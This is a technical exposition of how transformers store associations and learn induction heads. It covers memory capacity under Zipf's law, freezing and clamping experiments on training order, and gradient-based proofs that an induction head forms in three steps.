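When the matrix can't hold all the pairs, it matters which ones it stores most strongly. In natural text, the frequency of the x-th most common word is roughly proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$ (Zipf's law), where α is a fixed exponent unrelated to the coefficients $\alpha_{ij}$. Cabannes and colleagues assume that inputs follow this law, that the number of inputs is unlimited, and that each input has one correct output. They then compare ways of choosing the strength q(x) with which the matrix stores input x.

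If the strength equals the frequency, the common pairs prevent the rare ones from being recovered. An input x is recoverable roughly when d·q(x)² exceeds the sum of all the squared strengths, which is a constant here. That holds for the first $d^{1/(2\alpha)}$ inputs, which is on the order of ten when α = 2 and d = 10,000. The error is the combined frequency of the remaining inputs. It falls only as $d^{-(\alpha-1)/(2\alpha)}$, or $d^{-1/4}$ for α = 2, so halving it requires a d 16 times as large.

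Storing only the most common inputs, all with equal strength, works much better. With d-dimensional vectors, about d inputs fit, apart from logarithmic factors, and the error falls as $d^{-(\alpha-1)}$. For α = 2, using 16 times as many dimensions cuts the error to a sixteenth. Cabannes and colleagues proved that no choice of strengths improves on this rate in the worst case. Storing every input with equal strength fails once there are more inputs than the matrix can hold, because interference then affects the common inputs as much as the rare ones. In their simulation with 100 inputs, the error stayed high while d was below 100 and dropped quickly above it.

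The strengths depend on the settings of gradient descent. A single step on a very large batch adds each pair in proportion to its frequency, which is the poor scheme. Many steps on small batches, with a large step size, bring the strengths closer to equal, because a pair that the matrix already predicts well has a small gradient and hardly grows. When capacity is limited, however, large steps can make each newly stored pair partly erase older ones. Cabannes and colleagues saw this in a run with ten inputs and vectors of length 5, where small steps preserved the old pairs but never stored the rare ones. They also found that Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight, reduced the error, and they suggest that it does so by evening out the strengths.

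These results concern a single matrix with given inputs and outputs. *Learning Associative Memories with Gradient Descent* (Cabannes, Simsek and Bietti, 2024) describes the training of such a matrix as the motion of particles whose interactions depend on token frequencies and the overlaps between embeddings. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) studies bigram prediction under Zipf's law and limited capacity, without attention. In the trigger task, the matrices also depend on one another, so how soon a pair is stored depends only partly on its frequency.

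### Factorised matrices, sets and nonlinear layers

Standard attention heads use the product of two narrower matrices between query and key instead of a single d × d matrix. The inner width m that the two matrices share is often much smaller than d. Giorlandino and colleagues calculated how this width affects capacity, measured as $n\ln n/d^2$. A full matrix reaches 0.50, a product with m = d/2 reaches 0.46, and one with m = d/4 reaches 0.31, so a quarter of the width retains about 62% of the capacity. They proved that these levels are attainable, but proved that they are the maximum only for a variant in which each input has its own separate set of wrong outputs.

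A linear memory also has a limit that does not depend on its size. The matrix acts separately on each vector in the residual stream's sum: $W(u_a+u_b)=Wu_a+Wu_b$. This is useful when only one of the vectors matters, because the matrix can ignore the rest. But as Bietti and colleagues point out, it also means that the matrix cannot give the set {a, b} an output unrelated to its outputs for a and b.

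Suppose a memory should answer x for the sets {a, b} and {c, d}, and y for {a, d} and {c, b}. Let D be the score of x minus the score of y. Since scores add up,

$$D(a,b)+D(c,d)=D(a,d)+D(c,b)$$

The left side should be positive and the right side negative, so no linear matrix can give all four answers. With random triggers, whether to copy or use the global table can depend on such a combination of the current character and the one the induction head has retrieved.

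A feed-forward layer with a nonlinear activation removes the limit. The activation is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A hidden unit that computes $\text{ReLU}(u_a\cdot x+u_b\cdot x-1)$ is about 0 if x contains only one of the vectors $u_a$ and $u_b$, and about 1 if it contains both. The layer can then link this unit to any output.

Nonlinearity can also suppress interference. Cabannes and colleagues consider a memory with one hidden unit per stored input. Each unit subtracts a threshold from the overlap before applying ReLU, so small accidental overlaps become exactly zero. The number of pairs this memory can hold grows exponentially with d, but it needs a separate vector for every pair, so the number of weights grows with the number of pairs. Wang and Sato's feed-forward layer for the trigger task is similar but has no threshold. Each row of its first matrix is a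 token's embedding, and the matching column of its second matrix holds that token's log-probabilities. For 65 characters and d = 128, the two matrices have 16,640 entries, slightly more than the 16,384 of the linear $W_F$.

All these capacities assume random embeddings that stay fixed, but most language models train theirs. When Cabannes and colleagues trained the embeddings along with the matrix, on 100 inputs with five possible outputs, they reached zero error with vectors of length 2. The input embeddings had clustered near their output vectors, so the matrix had little left to store. They doubt that this is realistic when several heads with different tasks share the same embeddings. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, nevertheless treat storage in the embeddings as a serious alternative to the associative-memory account. They proved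 that a one-layer transformer with learned embeddings can memorise random one-to-one facts with vectors whose length grows only as the logarithm of the number of facts.

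## Training experiments: the order in which the parts are learned

To see whether training produces the weights that solve the trigger task, Bietti and colleagues trained the simplified model and tracked throughout how much of the expected content each of the four trained matrices held. The model learned the global bigrams first. Within the induction head, it learned the output matrix before the two attention matrices.

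### Set-up and measures

Each training batch contained 512 new sequences, or about 131,000 characters. In the main runs, the triggers were random and the outputs uniform. Training used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which moves the weights along a decaying sum of the gradients from recent batches, so that the noise in single batches partly cancels out.

Two of the measures are losses on the model's predictions. The global loss covers predictions after ordinary characters, and the in-context loss covers predictions after repeated triggers. Bietti and colleagues computed both on each batch before training on it.

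The other measures look inside the matrices. If a matrix W should link each input i to an output j for every pair in a set M, its memory recall probe is

$$R(W)=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\mathbb{1}\Bigl\{\arg\max_{j'}\,v_{j'}^\top W u_i=j\Bigr\}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise, so R is the fraction of pairs for which the correct output gets the highest score. For $W_O^2$, the inputs are the 65 remapped character embeddings, and a random matrix would get about 1 in 65 right.

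The probe doesn't measure the margin by which the correct score exceeds the others. Attention over a long sequence is sharp only when this margin is wide, so $W_K^1$ can hold all the correct associations before they have much effect on the model's predictions.

$W_F$ has to hold whole probability distributions, so recall of a single output per character would be too crude. Bietti and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, which is zero only if the two are identical:

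$$\frac{1}{65}\sum_{k=1}^{65} d_{KL}\bigl(\text{softmax}(W_U W_F\,w_E(k)),\;\pi_b(\cdot\mid k)\bigr)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix whose rows are the output vectors. The formula tests the predictions that $W_F$ would make without the attention heads. It weights every character equally, so a rare capital letter counts as much as e.

### Training all the matrices together

When all four matrices were trained at once, the global loss and the KL divergence dropped early in training. The current character's embedding is present at its own position from the start and predicts the next character well, while the attention heads at first add little more than noise.

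Recall in $W_O^2$ also rose quickly, but in-context accuracy improved only a little at that stage. Attention was still nearly uniform, so the second head retrieved a mixture of the whole sequence, and the correct output was only one part of it. Accuracy became high only later, which Bietti and colleagues attribute to the slower learning of the attention matrices $W_K^1$ and $W_K^2$.

A single run like this cannot show whether the global bigrams slowed the learning of the induction head. Bietti and colleagues also trained a model without $W_F$, but they changed the loss, the number of triggers and the step size as well, so the speeds of the two runs cannot be compared fairly.

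Later in the joint run, with three random triggers, recall in $W_O^2$ fell slightly and the predictions of $W_F$ moved away from the true bigrams. Bietti and colleagues describe the two matrices as competing, and suggest that $W_F$ had begun to use information from the induction head. The input to $W_F$ includes the induction head's output, which, with random triggers, could help indicate whether the current character is a trigger in this sequence. Storing the plain bigram table would then no longer be the best use of the weights in $W_F$, and the formulas for its expected content would no longer apply.

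This explanation is a conjecture, and Bietti and colleagues report no experiment that tests it. The architecture allows a simpler possibility as well. The induction head's output reaches the logits both directly and through $W_F$, so its total effect depends on the product

$$(I+W_F)\,W_O^2$$

where I is the identity matrix. Training can change $W_O^2$ and make up for the change in $W_F$ without altering what the model copies. Bietti and colleagues acknowledge some redundancy of this kind in the simplified model. A small fall in a probe therefore does not have to mean that the predictions became worse.

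### Freezing some of the matrices

To find out which parts depend on which, Bietti and colleagues removed the feed-forward layer and trained only on the outputs of repeated triggers. They used five random triggers. In each run, they froze one or more matrices at their random starting values for the first 300 steps and then trained everything.

| Trained during the first 300 steps | Frozen | Result before step 300 |
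|---|---|---|
| $W_K^1$ and $W_K^2$ | $W_O^2$ | nothing learned |
| $W_O^2$ | $W_K^1$ and $W_K^2$ | right associations in $W_O^2$, poor accuracy |
| $W_O^2$ and $W_K^2$ | $W_K^1$ | $W_K^2$ learns comparatively easily |
| $W_O^2$ and $W_K^1$ | $W_K^2$ | $W_K^1$ learns with more difficulty |

The experiments show most clearly that attention can't be learned before $W_O^2$. Attending to the right character lowers the loss only if the head then raises that character's logit, and a random $W_O^2$ doesn't do this.

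$W_O^2$, by contrast, can be learned without trained attention matrices. When attention is nearly uniform, the head behaves like a bag-of-words model, whose output depends on what the sequence contains but not on the order. The correct output is always already in the sequence, while any other character may be absent. Over many sequences, this difference is enough for $W_O^2$ to learn to map each character to a prediction of itself.

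In a separate test, Bietti and colleagues estimated what a single gradient step would store in $W_O^2$. For each character k, they averaged the head's input over the cases in which k came next and subtracted the average over all cases. They then checked whether the difference pointed more towards k's own vector than towards any other character's. A few tens of thousands of characters, less than one training batch, gave a useful signal. When they trained $W_O^2$ by itself with 128-dimensional vectors, it learned within a few steps at a well-chosen step size. Lower-dimensional vectors made learning slower.

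The evidence that $W_K^2$ comes before $W_K^1$ is less decisive. Bietti and colleagues found it easier to learn $W_K^2$ with $W_K^1$ frozen than $W_K^1$ with $W_K^2$ frozen, but training the two together seemed to work better than either order, possibly because each improves the signal for the other. $W_K^2$ can begin to learn while the first head is untrained because that head still copies an average of the earlier characters, including the previous one.

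The recall of $W_K^1$ also rose much faster for the first 64 positions than for later ones. Bietti and colleagues think this is because the second head needs to find only one earlier occurrence of the trigger, and the first occurrence usually comes early in the sequence. Links for late positions were still weaker at the end of training. In $W_K^2$, links were also weaker for some triggers, apparently the capital letters, which are rarely triggers. The links in $W_O^2$ were about equally strong, as expected when all outputs are equally common.

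These runs had no feed-forward layer, so competition with the global bigrams cannot explain why attention depends on $W_O^2$. The induction head is learned slowly partly because of its own structure.

### Other models that learn in the same order

To check whether the result depended on their simplifications, Bietti and colleagues trained every parameter of a two-layer model, including the embeddings. They also replaced the linear feed-forward layer with a ReLU network and added layer normalisation, which rescales the vector at each position. The losses and recall probes behaved much as before. However, the probes test the stored associations less directly in this model, because the embeddings they use also change during training.

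A second check used four heads per layer. Most of the attention to the previous token came from one first-layer head, but several second-layer heads shared the induction behaviour. Bietti and colleagues show this model's attention patterns only after training, so the check gives no evidence about the order of learning. It does show why they preferred one head per layer, since with several heads a researcher can no longer say in advance which matrix should contain which association.

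Freezing parts of a model imposes an artificial order on training, and the model might learn the parts in a different order when they all train together. Muşat and colleagues study joint training in a cleaner setting. Each sequence contains random items, each followed by a label, and then repeats one of the items. The model has to predict the repeated item's label. Items and labels are new vectors every time, so the model has no fixed pairs to memorise in its weights.

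The model has two attention layers and a linear output layer, and all its weights start at zero. Muşat and colleagues proved that on this task 19 numbers are enough to describe the weights throughout training. Only three of them became large:

- one in the first layer, which makes each label attend to the item before it;
- one in the second layer, which makes the final item attend to the label whose item matches it;
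- one in the output layer, which turns the retrieved label into the answer.

Each number counted as learned once it passed ½. The output number passed first, then the second-layer number, then the first-layer number. When the other 16 numbers were fixed at zero, these three followed almost the same course, slightly faster. Bietti and colleagues inferred the same order by freezing parts of their model on a schedule, which was not done here. But this model is even simpler than theirs, and its task has no global bigrams.

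*Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) reports a similar lag in a shallow transformer trained on an artificial language. The output layer began to separate the relevant symbol from the others before the attention did. The model failed to learn the language correctly when the attention was updated only once and the output layer alone was trained after that.

### Making one part perfect from the start

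A frozen random matrix is useless to the rest of the model, so freezing one shows what the other parts can learn without it. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) instead made one part work perfectly from the first training step and observed how the remaining parts learned. This method, which they call clamping, fixes activations (the vectors and attention weights that the model computes for a given input) rather than weight matrices.

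Their sequences contain two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label. A third image then repeats one of the two characters, and the model has to give its label. For example, the correct answer after *A 0 B 1 A* is 0, where A and B are images. The standard version uses 50 characters and five labels. The labels are drawn at random for each sequence, so the model has no global associations to learn, as in the task of Muşat and colleagues. The experiment can therefore show how an induction head forms but not how it interacts with global bigrams. The model has two attention layers with eight heads each and no feed-forward layers.

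In ordinary training, accuracy stayed at about 50% for a long time and then rose abruptly to 99.99%. Guessing among all five labels would be right 20% of the time, so during the plateau the model had already learned to limit its guesses to the two labels in the sequence, with about equal probability for each. This resembles the stage at which $W_O^2$ has learned its associations but attention is still unfocused. The resemblance isn't exact, because some of the early improvement came from first-layer heads that wrote directly to the output.

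Why should the rise be so sudden? Singh and colleagues illustrate one possible cause with a toy model of three vectors whose product must match a target. Single numbers are enough to show the effect. Let the target be 1 and the loss

$$L=\tfrac12\,(1-abc)^2,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}=-(1-abc)\,bc$$

If a, b and c all start at 0.1, the gradient for a is about −0.01, because the other two factors are small. All three grow slowly until their product becomes noticeable, and then the loss falls quickly. If b and c are instead fixed at 1, the gradient for a starts at −0.9 and a approaches its target exponentially, with no plateau.

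Clamping some of the transformer's parts therefore tests whether the rest learns smoothly. Singh and colleagues clamped different combinations of parts in a model with one active head in the second layer.

| Perfect from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | everything | long plateau, then an abrupt fall |
| one first-layer head's attention to the previous token | the rest | almost unchanged |
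| attention and copying in the first layer | matching and output | the fall takes under half as long |
| the second head's attention | output | smooth exponential fall |
| output | first layer and matching | short plateau, and the fall takes a quarter as long |
| first layer and output | matching | close to exponential |

They concluded that three interacting parts produce the abrupt change: the first layer as a whole, the second head's matching, and its output. These correspond closely to $W_K^1$, $W_K^2$ and $W_O^2$ in the simplified model, although in that model frozen matrices do the first layer's copying, so it needs no training.

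The two studies agree on what the parts are and that copying to the output is learned early. At successive points of an ordinary training run, Singh and colleagues replaced the second head's attention with a perfect pattern and measured the loss. The loss fell earlier in training than when they perfected only the attention to the previous token, so the output part was ready before the rest. But none of their clamped runs left only the first layer to learn, so these runs do not show whether matching is learned before the previous-token head.

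A model can learn copying smoothly even when its attention is imperfect. Singh and colleagues also clamped a head so that it split its attention between the correct and the wrong label. Learning was slower the more even the split, and with an equal split the usual plateau returned because the model had to rely on its other heads. When the clamped head attended only to the wrong label, learning was smooth again. The model copied both labels from the context and subtracted the wrong one.

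### What probes and frozen weights can show

The clamping experiments also show that measures such as the recall probes can't establish why a part improves late. Singh and colleagues found that the output part also appeared to improve abruptly after a plateau in ordinary training, even though it learns smoothly when the attention is already right. A part that improves late may be hard to learn, or it may depend on another part that hasn't been learned yet. Either could explain the late rise of the attention matrices in the joint run of Bietti and colleagues. Their freezing experiment is better evidence because it changes what the model can learn from.

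When the frozen weights come from a trained model, the results can depend on which model it was. Singh and colleagues put the trained first layer of one network into a new one and trained the second layer. Learning was much faster if the donor network had started from the same random weights as the new one. All the donors had working previous-token heads, but each wrote its information into the residual stream in different directions, which the second layer had to learn to read. Singh and colleagues therefore clamped activations instead. Bietti and colleagues largely avoid the problem because they freeze matrices at their random starting values, and the directions in which the first head writes never change.

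### Which part causes a delay

Researchers can train the parts separately to find out which one is responsible when an induction head forms late. Singh and colleagues found that the abrupt improvement came later with more image classes, because matching took longer to learn, and with more labels, because copying to the output took longer to learn. In each case, the other part was unaffected.

The second result is more surprising, because earlier work concentrated on matching and often assumed that copying was easy. Copying can develop first and still determine when the head starts working. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models for the same reason, but they did not test this. Their findings about the three parts held in all five networks they trained from different random starting weights. The effect of the number of labels was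 less consistent, and some networks learned as quickly with 15 labels as with 10.

Additional second-layer heads sped up learning but were not necessary. In the full network, the strongest second-layer head could reach 98% accuracy by itself, and the other seven together did about as well. When Singh and colleagues trained networks with only one active second-layer head, each of the eight heads eventually solved the task, but later than the full network did. Single-head models make the order of learning easy to observe, but learning may therefore take longer in them than in models with more heads.

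The first layer also differed from the simplified model. Three of its heads attended to the previous token, and a single one could provide input to several induction heads. The other five helped copy labels. Removing their output while keeping the second layer's attention unchanged cut accuracy to 34%, whereas removing the output of the three previous-token heads in the same way left it at 99.85%. Copying in this network depends on both layers, whereas in the formulas for the simplified model it depends only on the second.

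## Theory: how gradient descent builds an induction head

In the freezing experiments, the two attention matrices learned nothing while the output matrix was still random. The gradient formulas explain why, and also how a feed-forward layer can begin to learn global bigrams at the first training step.

### The gradient of a single matrix

Take a matrix W that multiplies an input vector x, so that the logit of token k is $w_U(k)^\top Wx$. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that logit is the predicted probability $\hat p_k$, minus 1 if k is the actual next token y. The derivative of the logit with respect to W is the outer product $w_U(k)x^\top$. The chain rule multiplies the two:

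$$\nabla_W \ell=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\bigl(\hat p_k-\mathbb 1\{y=k\}\bigr)\,w_U(k)\,x^\top$$

A gradient descent step moves W against the gradient. This strengthens the link from x to the correct token and weakens the link to every other token in proportion to the probability the model gave that token.

If x is simply the embedding of the current token i, averaging over the data gives

$$\nabla_W L=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}p(i)\,\bigl(\hat p(k\mid i)-p(k\mid i)\bigr)\,w_U(k)\,w_E(i)^\top$$

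where p(i) is the frequency of token i. Bietti and colleagues conclude that gradient descent itself produces an associative memory. The trained matrix also contains a multiple of the random matrix that training started from, but this adds only a little noise when the vectors are long.

In the invented language from the first section, the true probabilities of a, b and c after a are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. If W starts at zero, the model predicts 1/3 for each. The first step changes the three coefficients in proportion to −0.23, −0.13 and +0.37, so the model immediately gives c the highest probability. Later steps shrink as the predictions approach the true probabilities. The loss is a convex function of W, so there are no poor local minima where training could get stuck.

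The three changes add up to zero, because the predicted and the true probabilities both sum to 1. With orthogonal embeddings, the coefficients for a therefore end up at −0.88, −0.19 and 1.07, which are the logarithms of the true probabilities minus their average. They give the same predictions as the plain logarithms in the earlier formula for $W_F$.

### How averaging removes irrelevant information

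Inside a transformer, the input x is usually a sum of several vectors, only some of which help to predict the next token. From the formula that Bietti and colleagues derive for this case, a gradient step moves W in the direction

$$-\nabla_W L=\sum_{k=1}^{N}P_k\,w_U(k)\,\bigl(\mu_k-\hat\mu_k\bigr)^\top$$

Here $P_k$ is the share of examples in which k comes next, and $\mu_k$ is the average input over those examples. $\hat\mu_k$ is the average input over all examples, weighted by how strongly the model predicts k in each. If the model is untrained and all tokens are equally common, $\hat\mu_k$ is the average of all inputs. The first step therefore links k to the difference between the average input that precedes k and the average over all inputs.

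Their example is a model that has to predict y from $x=w_E(y)+p_t$, where the position t is random and has nothing to do with y. The average input for the answer k is $w_E(k)+\bar p$, where $\bar p$ is the average position vector. The average over all examples is $\bar w_E+\bar p$, where $\bar w_E$ is the average embedding. Subtracting one from the other removes $\bar p$, and a step of size η from zero gives

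$$W=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}w_U(k)\,\bigl(w_E(k)-\bar w_E\bigr)^\top$$

After one gradient step with 65 tokens, η = 1 and orthogonal vectors, the classifier gives the correct token a score of 0.0151 and every wrong token a score of −0.0002, regardless of position.

The cancellation works because position and answer are independent. If some answers tended to come late in the sequence, part of the position vector would remain in the difference, which would be useful because position would then help predict the answer. The example also assumes unlimited data. In a finite sample, the positions that occur with each answer differ slightly by chance, which leaves some noise in the matrix. Bietti and colleagues call the single step highly idealised and leave the finite case open.

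### Why the feed-forward layer has a head start

The input to $W_F$ contains the current token's embedding at full strength from the start. The input to $W_O^2$ is at first an average over all T positions in the sequence, so each occurrence of a token has a weight of only 1/T.

To compare the two roughly, suppose a character makes up 1/65 of the text and a particular successor follows it half the time. The first step, with η = 1, stores that pair in $W_F$ with a strength of 0.0075. In the simplified task described below, the first step gives each right link in $W_O^2$ a strength of about 1/(65 × 256), or 0.00006, over a hundred times smaller. Even this is an overestimate, because it assumes that every training example is a repeated trigger.

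The dilution also affects the prediction. Under uniform attention, a link of strength 1 in $W_O^2$ raises the correct logit by only 1/256 for each occurrence of the token. This is why the early rise of recall in $W_O^2$ barely improved in-context accuracy in the joint run.

On these grounds Bietti and colleagues expect $W_F$ to learn the global bigrams first, but they argue for this informally and do not prove it. (*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* adds an argument about noise in the gradients.)

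They also expect that once the model knows the global bigrams, most of what is left to learn will be the outputs of triggers. The loss on ordinary characters stays above zero because their successors vary. But if the triggers are fixed and the model predicts the right probabilities after ordinary characters, its errors there average to zero in every context, so those characters add only noise to the updates of each matrix. Learning the bigrams early may therefore help the induction head, because it removes a large and irrelevant part of the gradient. Ordinary characters and triggers are harder to separate when the triggers are random, because the model can't tell from the current character alone whether it is a trigger.

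### An induction head in three gradient steps

Bietti and colleagues prove that three gradient steps can build the induction head, one step each on $W_O^2$, $W_K^2$ and $W_K^1$, in that order. Their proof uses a simplified trigger task. Each sequence has one trigger, which occurs exactly twice, first at position $t_q$ and then at the final position $T$. All the distributions are uniform, including the global bigrams. The loss covers only the prediction after $T$, where the right answer is the output token at $t_o=t_q+1$. The model has no feed-forward layer, all three matrices start at zero, and each gradient is an average over unlimited data.

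**The output matrix.** With uniform attention, $W_O^2$ receives the average of everything in the sequence. Compare the sequences whose answer is k with sequences in general. The token at $t_o$ is k in the first group and random in the second, while the tokens everywhere else have the same distribution in both. Subtracting the two averages therefore leaves only the contribution of position $t_o$, which has a weight of 1/T. After one step,

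$$w_U(k)^\top W_O^2W_V^2\,w_E(j)\approx\frac{\eta}{NT}\,\mathbb 1\{j=k\}+O\!\left(\frac{\eta}{N^2T}\right)$$

where O(·) marks a term of at most that order. Each token now has its strongest link to its own output vector, which is what the induction head needs.

The step also stores links that do not belong in the ideal matrix. The first head copies an average of earlier tokens to every position, so remapped traces of the answer also appear at positions after $t_o$. If $t_o$ is near the middle of the sequence, the links from these traces are about 0.7 times as strong as the correct ones. Bietti and colleagues suggest that later training may remove the extra links once the attention is focused.

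Predictions remain close to chance, and a larger step would not help, because the average does not distinguish the answer from the other tokens. The trigger stands out slightly because it occurs twice, but its identity does not help predict its output.

**The second attention matrix.** At $W_K^2=0$, every position has an attention weight of 1/T. Slightly raising the score of one position increases its weight and takes the same amount from the others. With $\Phi_2=W_O^2W_V^2$, the direction in which a gradient step moves $W_K^2$ is

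$$\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E\Bigl[\bigl(\mathbb 1\{y=k\}-\hat p_k\bigr)\,\bigl(w_U(k)^\top\Phi_2x_t\bigr)\;x_T\,(x_t-\bar x)^\top\Bigr]$$

where $x_t$ is the vector at position t and $\bar x$ is the average over positions. The second bracket is the amount that copying from position t would add to the logit of k. If $W_O^2$ is zero, this amount is zero and $W_K^2$ cannot move. If $W_O^2$ is random, the amount is small and unrelated to the answer. This is why training the attention matrices achieved nothing while the output matrix was frozen.

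After the first step, the bracket is about α = η/(NT) wherever the token is k and close to zero elsewhere. The gradient therefore links the query to whatever distinguishes the keys at positions that hold the answer. At this stage the key at $t_o$ contains an average of the first $t_o$ tokens, including the trigger, which has a weight of $1/t_o$. If $t_o$ is halfway through the sequence, that weight is 2/T. The trigger's average weight over all positions is only about 0.7/T, because the keys before its first occurrence do not contain it and later keys dilute it. For a sequence of 256 tokens the difference is about 0.005, which is small but systematic. No other token has a comparable advantage, so $W_K^2$ learns to link each trigger to its own remapped copy.

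To derive this, Bietti and colleagues simplify the architecture again. They use only the first head's output as keys and only the original embeddings as queries and values.

**The first attention matrix.** The second head can now look for the trigger, but it finds traces of it at every position from $t_q$ onwards. It tends to retrieve the trigger itself, which is usually the wrong answer, so predictions are still near chance. To compute the gradient of $W_K^1$, Bietti and colleagues replace the second layer's softmax with a linear approximation around zero. Attention from position t to an earlier position s then helps when the token at t is the answer and the token at s is the trigger. In every sequence this holds for $t=t_o$ and $s=t_o-1$, while other pairs meet the condition only by chance. For s ≤ t, one step gives

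$$p_t^\top W_K^1p_s\approx\frac{\eta\,\alpha\alpha'(T-1)}{T^2\,t}\left\{P(t_q=t-1)\left(\mathbb 1\{s=t-1\}-\frac1t\right)+O\!\left(\frac1N\right)\right\}$$

where α′ is the strength of the links in $W_K^2$. The highest score goes to the previous position, as a previous-token head requires. A large enough step then makes both attention patterns sharp.

### Limits of the three-step theorem

Bietti and colleagues choose the order of the steps, and their choice matches the order in which the matrices can start to learn. In their simplified model, the gradient of $W_K^2$ contains $W_O^2$ as a factor, and the gradient of $W_K^1$ contains both of the other matrices. If all three start at zero and train together, the first gradient step can change only $W_O^2$, the second can also change $W_K^2$, and the third can change all three. This explains which matrix must start first but not how long each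 takes, because in ordinary training all three keep changing for many steps and the predictions change with them.

The theorem does not prove that a transformer learns global bigrams before it forms an induction head. The model in the theorem has no feed-forward layer, and the global bigrams are uniform, so such a layer would have nothing to learn.

The proof also guarantees less than it may seem to for the models in the experiments. For $W_K^2$, the final estimate is

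$$w_E(j)^\top W_K^2\,w_1(i)\approx\frac{\alpha\eta}{NT}\left\{\Omega\!\left(\frac1T\right)\mathbb 1\{i=j\}+O\!\left(\frac TN\right)\right\}$$

where $w_1(i)$ is the remapped copy of token i, and Ω(·) marks a term of at least the given order. The signal is certain to exceed the error only if 1/T is much larger than T/N, so the vocabulary must be much larger than the square of the sequence length. For T = 256, that means far more than 65,536 tokens. The experiments used 65. Ignoring unknown constants, the bound on the error in that case is about a thousand times the signal.

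Training worked anyway, so the true error must be much smaller than the bound. The term T/N comes from positions that hold the answer by chance. To bound their effect, Bietti and colleagues add the size of these positions' average contribution when the answer is k to the size of their average contribution overall. The gradient contains the difference between the two averages, which should be small because the tokens at those positions do not depend on the answer. They note that a finer argument could exploit this. Other error terms are of order 1/N and, taken at face value, would still require a vocabulary larger than the sequence length. The theorem is best read as an account of where the signal comes from, and its guarantee holds only for very large vocabularies and fairly short sequences.

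Some of the other simplifications look less serious. Bietti and colleagues show that if a model has separate query and key matrices, both randomly initialized, updates like those from one gradient step on each matrix give a product with the same associations as the single matrix. The random start is necessary because if both matrices were zero, neither would have a gradient.

They also analyse how layer normalisation affects a single associative memory, W. When the model rescales the output Wx to length 1, the gradient loses the part that points along Wx. An association that W already stores well therefore stops growing, which should help rare tokens catch up with common ones. At random initialisation, Wx is nearly at right angles to every output vector, so normalisation hardly changes the first gradient steps.

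### Absolute and relative positions

The formula for $W_K^1$ divides the strength of the link from position t to t − 1 by t. Under uniform attention, position t gives each of the t available positions a weight of 1/t, so a small change in one score has less effect at later positions. The link is also proportional to the probability that the trigger first occurs at t − 1. In the theorem's set-up, this probability is about the same for every position before the last, but in the full task a frequent trigger nearly always appears early. A character with a 1/65 chance of appearing at each position has appeared by position 128 in about 86% of sequences.

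The links of late positions grow more slowly than those of early positions, but they have to be stronger to focus attention.

But the factor 1/t scales the signal and the error term equally, so it alone does not explain why a probe would find wrong associations at late positions. The falling probability of a first occurrence reduces only the signal. Interference between position vectors also matters. With 128 dimensions, the vectors overlap enough for a strong early link to add noise of about a tenth of its strength to the scores at other positions, and a late link much weaker than this noise is likely to be undetectable. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the vectors have enough dimensions to be practically orthogonal.

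Wang and Sato proposed relative positions as a remedy. In their model, the first head's key for an earlier token is the sum of that token's embedding and a vector $r_{-i}$, which means "i places before the current position". The query is just the current token's embedding. A previous-token head then needs the matrix

$$W_K^1=\sum_{k}w_E(k)\,r_{-1}^\top$$

which links every token to "one place back". This takes one link per token instead of one per position.

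They trained the same three matrices, in the same order and under nearly the same assumptions, and proved that the strength of the new link is proportional to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{P(t_q=t-1)}{t}$$

apart from smaller terms. This sum does not depend on where the current token stands. Early positions still supply most of the signal, but what the model learns from them applies equally at position 250.

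Relative positions also have a drawback, because the link now starts from the current token. If a token never appeared in training, $W_K^1$ contains no link for it, and nothing makes the first head attend to the token before it. Wang and Sato point out that only the absolute version can attend to the previous token when the current one is new.

They trained both kinds of model on 256-token sequences from the trigger task. With absolute positions, $W_K^1$ failed to store most of the associations for positions beyond 128, even though those positions occurred in training. With relative positions, it stored over 90% of the desired associations. One recall figure covers positions and the other covers tokens, but the model with absolute positions did fail at late positions, as the theory would suggest.

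In a second test, they trained the models on sequences of 128 tokens and evaluated them on sequences of 256.

| Positions | Measure | Up to 128 | Up to 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| absolute | accuracy | 83% | 79% |
| absolute | attention to the previous token | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| relative | accuracy | 87% | 90% |
| relative | attention to the previous token | 0.95 | 0.93 |

This second test provides little evidence about the factor 1/t, because the absolute model never saw the later positions in training and could not have learned links for them. It does show that a faulty previous-token head can have only a small effect on accuracy. Attention to the previous token fell by almost two thirds, but accuracy fell by only about four percentage points. The second head needs only one earlier occurrence of the trigger, and there is usually one among the early positions, where the links still work. As Wang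 and Sato note, the absolute model fails when a trigger first occurs in the second half of the sequence, but such sequences are unusual in this task.

### Following a whole training run

Three isolated steps cannot show how long an induction head takes to form. Muşat and colleagues instead analysed continuous training on their task, which has n pairs of items and labels followed by a repeated item. They used symmetry to prove that the 19 numbers described earlier are enough to specify all of their model's weights at any point in training.

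Items and labels are random vectors that point in every direction with equal probability. Rotating or reflecting all of them in the same way leaves the data distribution unchanged, so the average gradient must also stay the same. Such a transformation, with matrix $E$, turns each block $G$ of the gradient that links items or labels to one another into $E^\top GE$, so $G = E^\top GE$ for every $E$. Reversing the sign of one coordinate shows that the off-diagonal entries of $G$ are zero, and swapping two coordinates shows that the diagonal entries are equal. $G$ is therefore a single number times the identity matrix.

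Similar arguments apply to the position vectors. Their blocks have two numbers each, because a fixed matrix relates a label's position vector to that of its item, and each block can also contain a multiple of this matrix. Blocks that would link positions to items or labels must be zero. Weights that start at zero have this structure, and gradient steps preserve it. With vectors of length 64, for example, the model has 114,688 weights, but training can move them only along 19 directions.

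The proof needs weights that start exactly at zero and gradients averaged over the entire data distribution. When Muşat and colleagues trained the model with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the final weights still had the predicted structure. That only three of the 19 numbers become large is an experimental finding, which they did not prove. (The three correspond to the parameters of a simpler model that Reddy had proposed in 2023 without deriving it from gradient descent.)

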